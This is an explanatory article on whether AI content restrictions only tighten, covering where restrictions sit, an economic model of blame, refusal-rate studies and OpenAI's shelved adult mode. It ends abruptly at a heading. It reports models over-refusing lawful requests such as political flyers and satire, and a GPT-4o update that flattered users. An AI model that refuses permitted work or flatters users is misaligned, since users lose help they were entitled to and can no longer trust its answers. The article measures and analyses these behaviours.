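# Do content restrictions on AI models only tighten, and how could they be made reversible?

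## What content restrictions are and what a one-way ratchet would be

A content restriction on an AI model is any rule or mechanism that stops the model from giving a certain kind of answer or help. AI companies restrict help with weapons, hacking, sexual material and much else, and governments add restrictions by law. Users usually encounter a restriction as a refusal, in which the model declines to do some or all of what they asked.

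Restrictions prevent some harm but also keep users from getting some help. One hypothesis is that they accumulate regardless of which effect is larger, because whoever loosens a restriction gets blamed if harm follows, while whoever keeps it is rarely blamed for the help users didn't get. Restrictions would then tighten after incidents but not loosen in quiet periods. Such a process is usually called a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

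How easily a restriction can be reversed depends partly on where in the system it sits. A company can delete some restrictions in an evening, but removing others takes a new round of training or an act of parliament.

### Where a restriction can sit

Suppose a programmer maintains an old web server for a small firm. A flaw in the server's software became public last month, and the owner will not pay for an upgrade. The programmer asks an AI model to write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, so that the owner can watch a break-in happen.

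In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, lists the points at which companies shape what a model will produce. These are the choice of training data, later training, system-level instructions and automatic guardrails, all informed by the company's terms of use and, less directly, by national law. The programmer's request can fail at any of these points.

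| Layer | What stops the exploit request | Rough time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's words, tell it to decline | Hours |
| Classifier | A smaller AI system scores the request as hacking and blocks it | Hours to days to move the cut-off score; weeks to retrain |
| Usage policy | The company's terms forbid exploit code, and the company may suspend customers who ask for it | Days to months |
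| Later training | The model has learned from rewarded examples to decline such requests | Weeks to months, often only with the next model |
| Training data | The model has seen too little exploit code to write one that works | Months, for a new round of training |
| Law | A statute bars the company from giving this help, whatever the company would prefer | Months to years |

The times for classifiers, policies, training data and laws are estimates based on the work involved. They assume that only one layer blocks a request, but often several do. If the company removes the ban on exploit code from its usage policy but doesn't change the classifier, the programmer still gets the same refusal.

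On April 25, 2025, OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and encourage their anger and doubts. As a quicker remedy than a full rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a running log of AI news. It began restoring the earlier version on April 28, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This case involved flattery rather than a refusal, but a company can remove a refusal in the same two ways. A rollback also removes everything else that was new in the update.

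Changing a model's behavior through later training is slower. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the pattern also spread to responses without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and didn't get the fix. OpenAI instead added a line to the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that let users remove the line.

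A refusal can presumably spread in the same way, from the requests it was meant for to others that resemble them. Nobody wrote the resulting restriction, so it appears in no list of rules. The Oversight Board may have found an example when it asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries whose laws permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries whose laws restrict it, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board could not tell which layer was responsible. If a company cannot tell either, it does not know what to change to lift the restriction.

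The best example for training data is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning Moonshot publishes the files that make up the model and anyone can download and run them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported growing fear at the time that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more training on top.

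During that extra training, the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws kept rising. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's explanation that the general data contained some security material and that reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, included some security tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material and tasks left in solved 90.5% of the tests, and the released version solved 81%.

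The cuts did reduce the model's skill, doubling its failure rate, but only to a limited extent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cuts took back about a sixth of what the extra training had added. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts therefore prevent less uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the uncut model than with everything else available, than the 9.5 points suggest.

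Undoing the restriction would be unusually easy for Moonshot, because it trained an unfiltered version for comparison. Most companies that filter training data have no such version and would have to repeat the training. People who download the model can also train it further on security material. Constantin points out that no one can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the misuse risk from such models "persistent and irreversible". This is a good reason to be more cautious before an open release than before a change to a system prompt, but it applies to loosening restrictions rather than adding them.

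Moonshot's stated principle is that open models should not extend what hackers can do. It justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A limit defined that way loosens as closed models improve, without anyone having to argue for the change.

### False positives and false negatives

Removing training data leaves both the programmer with the old server and a thief with a slightly worse exploit. A classifier is meant to tell them apart, but it can block harmless requests (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives). Frequent false positives are called over-refusal.

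With a given classifier, a company can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose 10,000 people ask for exploits in a day and 100 of them mean harm. At one setting, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 and flags 5% of everyone else, so it misses 10 harmful requests (false negatives) and blocks 495 harmless ones (false positives). At a stricter setting, it catches 97 and flags 15% of everyone else, which stops seven more harmful requests but blocks 990 more harmless ones. Those 990 are a safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. To inconvenience these users less, some companies use a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic has both widened and narrowed such a margin, with the biology and cybersecurity filters on its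 model Claude Fable 5.

The two errors differ in how visible they are. If one of the ten exploits empties a hospital's database, there is a victim, a date and probably a news story. The error affecting the 495 programmers is harder to see because they just try something else.

### Three claims that are often run together

The ratchet hypothesis starts from that difference in visibility. But people who hold it tend to claim together that restrictions accumulate, that loosening a restriction draws more blame than keeping it, and that restrictions cannot be undone. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

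One can check whether restrictions have accumulated by counting them. OpenAI's image generator is a small example of safeguards accumulating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes that version's safeguards as those for version 1.5 "with additional safeguards", and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the next version in almost the same terms. But the number of safeguards can rise while the number of refusals falls. More safeguards can mean more precise ones, and a company that can pick out the few dangerous requests has less need to ban a whole subject. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced sweeping prohibitions on images with finer-grained moderation, which allowed more than before.

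The claim about blame concerns motives, and someone who made such decisions has written about them. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the March 2025 change in her own post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She admits that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)" and that people rarely consider the harm done by inaction. She mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards" for that harm but finds it too morbid for her subject. Her post is good evidence that the pull toward restriction exists inside a company, and equally good evidence that a company can resist it, because she wrote it to announce a loosening.

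Content restrictions are mostly reversible in technical terms. A company can reverse most of its own within months, and some within a day. If one is still in place after three years, that is probably because nobody had a reason to remove it, or somebody had a reason to keep it, rather than because it couldn't be removed. Legal restrictions are partly an exception, since repeal needs a majority and a place on the legislative agenda.

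The remedies differ too. If the trouble is blame, then a faster way to retrain models will change very little.

### The blame argument as two inequalities

A little algebra shows what the blame argument needs in order to work. Suppose a company considers lifting its restriction on exploit code. Let N be the number of users who would gain and b the average gain to each, in money. Let p be the chance that lifting the restriction leads to a serious harm, and H the size of that harm. Counting everyone's gains and losses, lifting is worth it if

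N·b > p·H

The company does not feel all of these gains and losses. Of the users' gain it receives only a share s, through subscriptions and the like. If the harm occurs, the company pays a cost of blame B, in lawsuits, lost customers and angry legislators. If it looks only to its own interest, it lifts the restriction only if

s·N·b > p·B

For example, suppose one million users would gain $10 each, so N·b is $10 million. A 1% chance of a harm worth $200 million makes p·H $2 million. If the blame would also cost the company $200 million, p·B is $2 million too. Lifting the restriction would give people as a whole an expected net gain of $8 million. But if s is 5%, the company would gain only $500,000 and expect to lose $2 million from blame, so it keeps the restriction.

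The blame in this example is in exact proportion to the harm. The company still doesn't act, because it bears the whole harm and receives only a twentieth of the benefit. People who make the argument often stress hysterical headlines, which can push B above H or get the company blamed for harm that would have happened anyway, but the result doesn't depend on them. Where B equals H, the users' gain must be at least 1/s times the expected harm before the company acts. At 5% that is 20 times, and in the example the gain was only five times the expected harm.

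Is 5% realistic? Measurements of how the gains from new products divide suggest that it is about right on average. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. From the answers they estimated that users in the United States gain $172 billion a year beyond what they pay. The companies' consumer revenue for the entire world was about $14.2 billion, which is less than 8% of the two amounts together, and revenue is not yet profit. For 2024, Collis put the users' part at about 93%. A much older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, which NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports, gives innovators about 2.2% of the gains from innovation in American business since the war. The users' gain from AI has grown since the spring, to $183 billion in July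 2026 according to Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*

These figures are averages over everything people do with chatbots, and they exclude what businesses pay. For a particular restriction, s could be well above or below 5%. The survey also gives one reason to think that companies hear too little from the users who lose most, because revenue is a poor guide to how much people value the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that regular users valued them at about $37 a month more than infrequent users did, while paid subscribers valued them at only about $3 a month more than non-subscribers, other things equal.

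Competition can reverse the decision. Suppose a rival begins to write exploits for programmers with old servers. Users whom the first company refuses can now leave, and the company loses what they pay for everything else. If it lifts the restriction, it keeps those customers and perhaps wins some of the rival's, so its share s of the same $10 million is much larger. The company breaks even at s = 20%, where its share equals the $2 million of expected blame. At 25% its share is $2.5 million, so it lifts the restriction, even though the users' gain and the danger are the same as before.

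Something like this may have happened in March 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* observed that competitors such as xAI restricted images less, which may have pressured OpenAI to keep pace. That is an outside interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and Jang herself cited the everyday value to users.

Competition can also remove good restrictions, however, because the company's inequality does not include H, the expected harm. Suppose the expected harm is $15 million instead of $2 million, while the expected blame stays at $2 million because most victims never find out which model the attacker used. Lifting the restriction now makes people $5 million worse off on balance, but a company with s at 25% still lifts it. The inequality leads to excessive caution when s is low and B is high, and to recklessness in the reverse case. Anyone who uses the blame argument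 to show that restrictions are too tight therefore has to address how large s and B actually are.

Complaints can partly substitute for competition. If users post absurd refusals and newspapers pick them up, keeping a restriction may also cost the company something, which counts in favor of lifting it. In the original example, that cost would have to exceed $1.5 million. A government agency has less reason to lift a restriction because it earns nothing when users gain. Its s is close to zero, so without complaints or political pressure, even a small expected blame outweighs any benefit to users.

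### What a ratchet predicts

The inequalities explain why a decision-maker might keep a restriction that now does more harm than good, but to explain how restrictions change over time, we also have to consider incidents. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* quotes the economist Robin Hanson making this argument about regulation in general. Wherever people are free to act, something will occasionally go badly wrong. If rules tighten after each disaster but never loosen during the periods without one, they can only get stricter. Hanson concluded mockingly that a society that behaves like this might as well adopt the strict rules now rather than wait.

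If content restrictions on AI models work as a one-way ratchet, they should tighten soon after incidents and not loosen in quiet periods. A graph of their strictness over time would look like a staircase, rising at each incident and staying flat until the next.

Periods when restrictions don't change are weak evidence of a ratchet, because inertia produces them too. Organisations leave most of their rules alone most of the time because changing a rule takes work and the person who wrote it has often moved to another team. But inertia preserves lax rules as well as strict ones. If inertia were the only cause, a company with a permissive policy on exploit code would tend to keep it after a bad incident, just as a company with a strict policy keeps it through a calm year. A ratchet would make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Testing for one therefore means comparing how lax rules respond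 to pressure to tighten with how strict rules respond to similar pressure to loosen.

Quiet periods are also hard to interpret. A year without an AI-assisted break-in may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the restriction worked. Hanson assumes that a long calm should count in favour of loosening, but sometimes it should not. Evidence of a ratchet would be a restriction that stayed in place after the benefit to users of lifting it had come to exceed the expected harm, when the decision-maker could have known this. A restriction that stays because lifting it would still do more harm than good is not evidence of a ratchet.

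The Incidental Economist replied to Hanson that his argument is logically sound but historically false. Rules weaken when industries lobby, some administrations enforce them less than others, and technology changes until an old rule no longer covers what people do. OpenAI's loosening of March 2025 rules out the strictest version of the hypothesis for AI, in which restrictions never loosen. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which tightening is quicker, larger or more frequent than loosening. The point about enforcement applies especially to AI, because a company can move a classifier's cut-off score without telling anyone or changing its usage policy, and the programmer's request that failed on Monday then goes through on Tuesday. Since the published rules stay the same, someone has to put the same requests to successive models and count the refusals to detect the change.

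## Whether models refuse more or less than they used to

Several groups now count how often AI models refuse requests, and most of them test political and other contentious speech. On those topics, some large companies' models refuse much less than they did in 2024. The figures should be compared with care because the groups have changed their prompts, their judges and the products they test.

### Contentious speech

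SpeechMap, an open research project that volunteers run on donations, asks models to write things that many people would object to, such as attacks on governments, satire and unpopular moral arguments. Another AI model marks each answer as complete, evasive or a denial. A model's score is the share of its answers that are complete, so evasive answers lower it as much as denials do. As of a 2026 update, SpeechMap had collected 569,000 answers from 269 models, about 2,100 per model. About 64% were complete, 28% were denials and 7% were evasive.

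When SpeechMap launched in April 2025, TechCrunch used its data to report that OpenAI's models had become more likely over time to refuse political requests, and that the GPT-4.1 models released that month had only partly reversed the trend. SpeechMap later began ranking companies by a moving average of their models' scores that gives the most weight to recent releases. In the first ranking, xAI came first, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19. A low rank shows only that other companies' models are more permissive, so OpenAI could fall in the ranking without changing anything.

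Mistral took first place in 2026 mainly because xAI's score fell. xAI's Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% of requests in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, but only 62.6% with reasoning switched off. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned the model's behavior in only one mode, or that training it to reason may have skewed its behavior. A content policy is unlikely to call for a 36-point gap between two modes of the same model.

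xAI had already corrected one such slip. Its models usually scored above 90%, but grok-4-fast-reasoning scored 77.5%. After SpeechMap published the result, someone from xAI asked for a retest, because the company had changed the system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose to 94.1%, which means that about three quarters of the failures disappeared. The non-reasoning version went from 77.9% to 97.9%. Publication had made the refusals visible, and xAI removed them at the layer where that takes hours. But xAI says it aims to maximise users' control, so it had more reason than most companies to find the result embarrassing.

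These scores also depend on the judge. In 2026, SpeechMap replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, largely to save money. Judging one model now costs $0.66 instead of $9.91. When the project rejudged its whole collection, about 5% of the verdicts changed, mostly between "complete" and "evasive". These changes nearly cancelled out overall, and the share of complete answers moved by only 0.14 percentage points. For some models they didn't cancel:

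| Model | Score with old judge | Score with new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-3-mini | 53.7% | 64.3% |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 82.5% | 74.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% |

Anthropic's company score fell by 3.6 points although none of its models had changed, so comparing an old Claude score with a new one would wrongly suggest that Claude had become more restrictive. SpeechMap guards against this by rejudging old answers and keeping both sets of verdicts.

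The clearest comparison of 2024 with 2025 comes from Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They put lawful but controversial prompts to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in February 2024 and again in August and September 2025. Some prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, for instance that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting such a position. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did as asked and added counterarguments. The table shows the share of prompts the models accepted.

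| Company | Arguments, 2024 and 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 and 2025 | All prompts, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100%, 100% | 0%, 58% | 36%, 73% |
| Google | 70%, 100% | 33%, 85% | 46%, 91% |
| OpenAI | 100%, 100% | 56%, 68% | 71%, 80% |

In 2024, Anthropic's model would explain any of the positions but refused every request to write a post supporting one. By 2025, it fulfilled more than half of those requests.

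The team expanded its set of prompts to 64 between the two rounds, so the second round isn't an exact repeat of the first. A larger share of easy prompts could have raised acceptance rates by itself, but the share of argument prompts hardly changed. Anthropic's 2024 model accepted every argument prompt and none of the post prompts, so its overall acceptance rate of 36% must also be the share of argument prompts in that round. In 2025 that share was 24 out of 64, or 37.5%. The new topics may still have been easier than the old ones.

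OpenAI's rise from 71% to 80% may be due to chance. With 64 prompts, a model that accepts 80% of such requests in the long run will often score anywhere between 70% and 90%. The gains at Anthropic and Google are much too large to be explained by chance.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested models from five other companies only in 2025. Those from xAI, Meta and Mistral accepted 95% or more of prompts, while DeepSeek's accepted 80% and Alibaba's 53%. The DeepSeek and Alibaba models were the only ones to refuse any of the argument prompts, always on subjects sensitive in China, whose rules also cap refusals.

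A model can also restrict speech without refusing. Researchers at Princeton asked models for social media posts opposing a view, and some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, according to *New Report* (2025), The Future of Free Speech's press release for the study. If a company trained its model to do this instead of refusing, the number of refusals would fall, but users would get no more of what they asked for.

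### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

To test how models handle cases like the programmer with the old server, researchers use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because political prompts are a poor test of them. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse.

Röttger and colleagues built the test set XSTest from such requests in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about historical events. Raters mark each answer as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the share of harmless prompts refused is the model's false positive rate. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts that closely resemble the harmless ones, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

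Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of 80,000 prompts, in 2024. They had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and they used a panel of other models to remove any that still looked harmful. They also picked out about 1,000 especially difficult prompts and added a separate set of harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too. A company faces the same trade-off when it sets a classifier's cut-off score.

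Neither test estimates how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because both use prompts chosen or written to provoke one. In OR-Bench, the panel decides what counts as harmless, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes may be sensible. Both sets of prompts are public, and companies can train on them. A model may therefore do better on XSTest than its predecessor because it has learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, or only because it was trained on the test's prompts.

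Companies publish results from their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and in launch announcements. These mostly compare a new model with the one before it:

| Models compared | Change on harmless or lawful requests |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 45% fewer unnecessary refusals |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 (April 2025) | Refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% to below 2% |
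| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | More often gave general information in reply to an ambiguous request instead of refusing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer needless or judgmental caveats |

Every comparison points towards fewer refusals, but they can't be combined into one series because each company chose its own prompts and its own definition of a refusal. The choice of prompts makes a large difference. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 4 models in 2025 put refusals of harmless requests below 1%, while SpeechMap's judges marked most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as something other than complete. Both results can be right, though Anthropic's rate was so close to zero that further loosening could hardly lower it.

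Even one company's scores are hard to compare over time, because the tests change. OpenAI builds its tests from conversations in which its existing models did badly, and it retires tests that have become too easy for newer models. Scores on a new test therefore start low, and comparing them with the high scores on the old test would wrongly suggest that the models had got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable. OpenAI instead runs its older models on the new tests, so each card contains one sound comparison. Readers can combine these comparisons to learn the direction of change, but not its size.

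In the same card, OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over earlier models, meaning it handles harmful requests more safely and is more helpful with legitimate ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 people asking for exploits, such a model would stop more of the 100 who mean harm and turn away fewer of the other 9,900. It would do so by distinguishing the two groups more accurately, without looser rules, so these comparisons can't refute the claim that the rules only tighten. They do show that even if the rules keep tightening, legitimate users need not face more and more refusals.

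OpenAI runs the main tests on the model alone, without classifiers or the product's other safeguards. A test of this kind would miss the fallback filters on Claude Fable 5. Strictness also varies by user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, including requests that could serve good or bad ends. If the programmer asked for enough exploits to be flagged, he might get more refusals from Astra than from its predecessor, while the average user got fewer.

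### Why one month is not a trend

The Oversight Board found refusal rates of 14% for permissive countries and 34% for restrictive ones. All the queries date from March 2026, so the results show a difference between countries but not whether refusals have changed over time.

The ten models came from six companies. The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 usable answers. Specially built classifiers sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, agreeing with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

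The gap appeared only when the Board asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. When it asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a government or leader, the models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive countries. When it asked them to justify violence or depict it in satire, they refused 94% of the time for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the flyers and limericks about permissive countries and 59% of those about restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none.

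A single refusal rate of 34% could be part of a rise or a fall. Comparing older and newer models within the study may not reveal the trend either. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the following month, refused 7.5%. But Opus and Sonnet are different product lines, which Anthropic sells side by side at different prices, so the gap may have nothing to do with the date.

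The Oversight Board warns that models change often and that its results may not hold for later versions. It would have to repeat the study to find a trend, which would not be simple because some prompts named Gabriel Boric of Chile and Shigeru Ishiba of Japan, who have both left office. A second round would have to ask about former leaders or name their successors, and a model may treat a little-known successor differently. Measuring past changes is even harder, because companies withdraw old models and nobody can test them any more.

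### Decisions and accidents

In February 2025, OpenAI loosened the wording of its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave, by making intellectual freedom an explicit principle. Under the revised spec, users should be able to explore and debate any idea, however controversial, although the model should still decline to give, say, detailed instructions for building a bomb. The effect on the behavior of OpenAI's models is less clear. GPT-5, released six months later, accepted 80% of the think tank's prompts, a score that may not differ from OpenAI's in 2024, and OpenAI came 16th in SpeechMap's first ranking. The revision may have reduced refusals of requests that neither project tests.

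Google's election limits look more like a restriction that stays in place once imposed. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot would answer ahead of the next year's votes. The restriction had no end date. In March 2025, four months after the US presidential election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions.

Yet Google's acceptance rate in the think tank's tests had doubled by that summer. The most likely explanation is that the two results concern different products. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested the model through Google's interface for software developers, whereas TechCrunch tested the chatbot. The think tank's team also entered 12 of its prompts into each chatbot by hand and found no significant difference, but that is a small sample, and the prompts asked for arguments and posts rather than facts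 about candidates and officeholders.

By March 2026, some of the caution appeared to be in a Gemini model itself. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud provider's extra content filters, and Gemini 3 Flash was still among the models most reluctant to give political opinions. The Board thinks Google probably tuned it that way. But giving an opinion on a president differs from answering an election question, and the Board ran its queries eight months before the US midterms of November 2026. Its results therefore can't show whether the chatbot's limit outlasted that election too.

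Other changes may not be deliberate. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the larger of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in one test of long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI did not see more bad answers when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy, which suggests it had not loosened the rule on purpose. The model also did worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users. Retraining can therefore weaken a restriction within the model while an outside safeguard keeps the product about as strict as before.

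In the same release, OpenAI published its first tests of how its models treat users under 18, who are subject to stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. A higher score means that the model follows these rules more closely. The August models did about as well as the earlier ones. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had built the rules for teenagers into Astra's later training, so this tightening was deliberate.

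An outside test gave a less favorable result. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the teen version. The Institute also tested more than refusals, including whether parents received alerts when a teenager discussed suicide. OpenAI measured whether a model's answers followed OpenAI's rules, while the Institute judged whether the whole product was safe enough for children, so the model can improve by OpenAI's measure while the product falls short of the Institute's standard.

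Accidental changes make a ratchet harder to detect because they can tighten or loosen restrictions. The refusals in Grok 4.20's non-reasoning mode and the weaker answers about self-harm in GPT-5.6 Sol may both be by-products of training. The blame argument can still apply to how companies respond. If they quickly repair accidental loosening but leave accidental tightening alone, restrictions will accumulate without anyone deciding to add them. xAI's repair of grok-4-fast is a counterexample, but an outside group had to find the problem.

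### Does competition loosen restrictions?

A rival to the ratchet hypothesis predicts that competition will loosen restrictions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, from March 2026, argues that companies are dropping safeguards in a race to be first. Its main example is Anthropic, which had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay developing or releasing a dangerous model. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

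Anthropic's promise, though, was about whether to release a model, not what a released model may help with. A company can rush a model to market and add filters to justify the early release. In that case, competition would loosen limits on release and tighten restrictions on content. Axios gives no refusal rates, so its examples are weak evidence against the claim that content restrictions only tighten.

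In the article's other, more relevant example, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified networks. It says it has many of the same worries as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. If the critics are right, Anthropic kept its restriction and the department found another supplier. Counting each company's restrictions would miss this, because what people can do depends on the most permissive model that is good enough for the job.

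Axios also reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute, so a restriction can win customers as well as lose them. SpeechMap's rankings suggest that most customers don't care much whether a model refuses contentious requests, such as those for flyers and satire, because OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed among the largest AI companies while scoring near the bottom. Competition may still explain part of the fall in refusals since 2024, but none of these measurements can separate its effect from that of better training or a change of mind within the companies.

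The falling rates are good evidence against the claim that refusals only ever increase. They are weaker evidence about how blame affects refusals, because nearly all of them concern political speech or requests that were harmless to begin with. A satirical limerick rarely causes an injury that anyone can trace, and a company that refuses to write one may face anger from politicians and newspapers. Blame for answering most outweighs blame for refusing when requests concern weapons, hacking or self-harm, where a single bad answer can lead to a lawsuit or a death. No public project comparable to SpeechMap puts the same borderline requests on those subjects to successive generations of models.

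## ChatGPT and sexual content: a loosening that was announced and withdrawn

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults by December. OpenAI shelved the plan the following March, and as of September 2026 ChatGPT still refused such requests. The blame argument seems to fit this case well, since OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' deaths the whole time. But the company also had trouble building the safeguards the plan required, and that alone could have been enough reason to keep the restriction. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, often anonymously.

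### From the first lawsuit to the shelving

The ban on erotica dates from ChatGPT's early days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025). Altman still seemed content with the ban in August 2025, when he said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" (Fortune, 2025).

Late that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. A week later, OpenAI promised new guardrails for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The lawsuit exposed OpenAI to blame and also provided evidence of how its existing safeguards could fail, so the quick response doesn't show whether the company was reacting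 to the blame or the evidence.

On September 16, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even for a story, but that adults who asked for flirtation or for help with a story about suicide should get it. The system was therefore meant to allow looser rules for adults as well as enforce stricter ones for teenagers.

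Altman went further on October 14, writing on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had new tools and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*), and that verified adults would get erotica in December. Under the blame argument, we would not expect a chief executive to complain publicly, seven weeks after a lawsuit over a death, that a safety restriction had made the product less useful. But the remark may not have been a considered decision. Several people told Semafor that it was unplanned and surprised OpenAI's own press team. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

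OpenAI soon delayed the launch. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, after the company had improved its age prediction, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI tightened restrictions for teenagers on schedule. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added rules for users under 18 that month, and the company began rolling out age prediction on January 20.

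In early March, OpenAI delayed adult mode again to work on things that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* noted that the company still intended to launch the feature but gave no date. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely, and the company confirmed this the next day, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

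Little has changed since. The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in September that ChatGPT will talk about sex education, health and relationships but may refuse explicit material, and that OpenAI has neither set a date for adult mode nor formally cancelled it (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

### What a 10% error means

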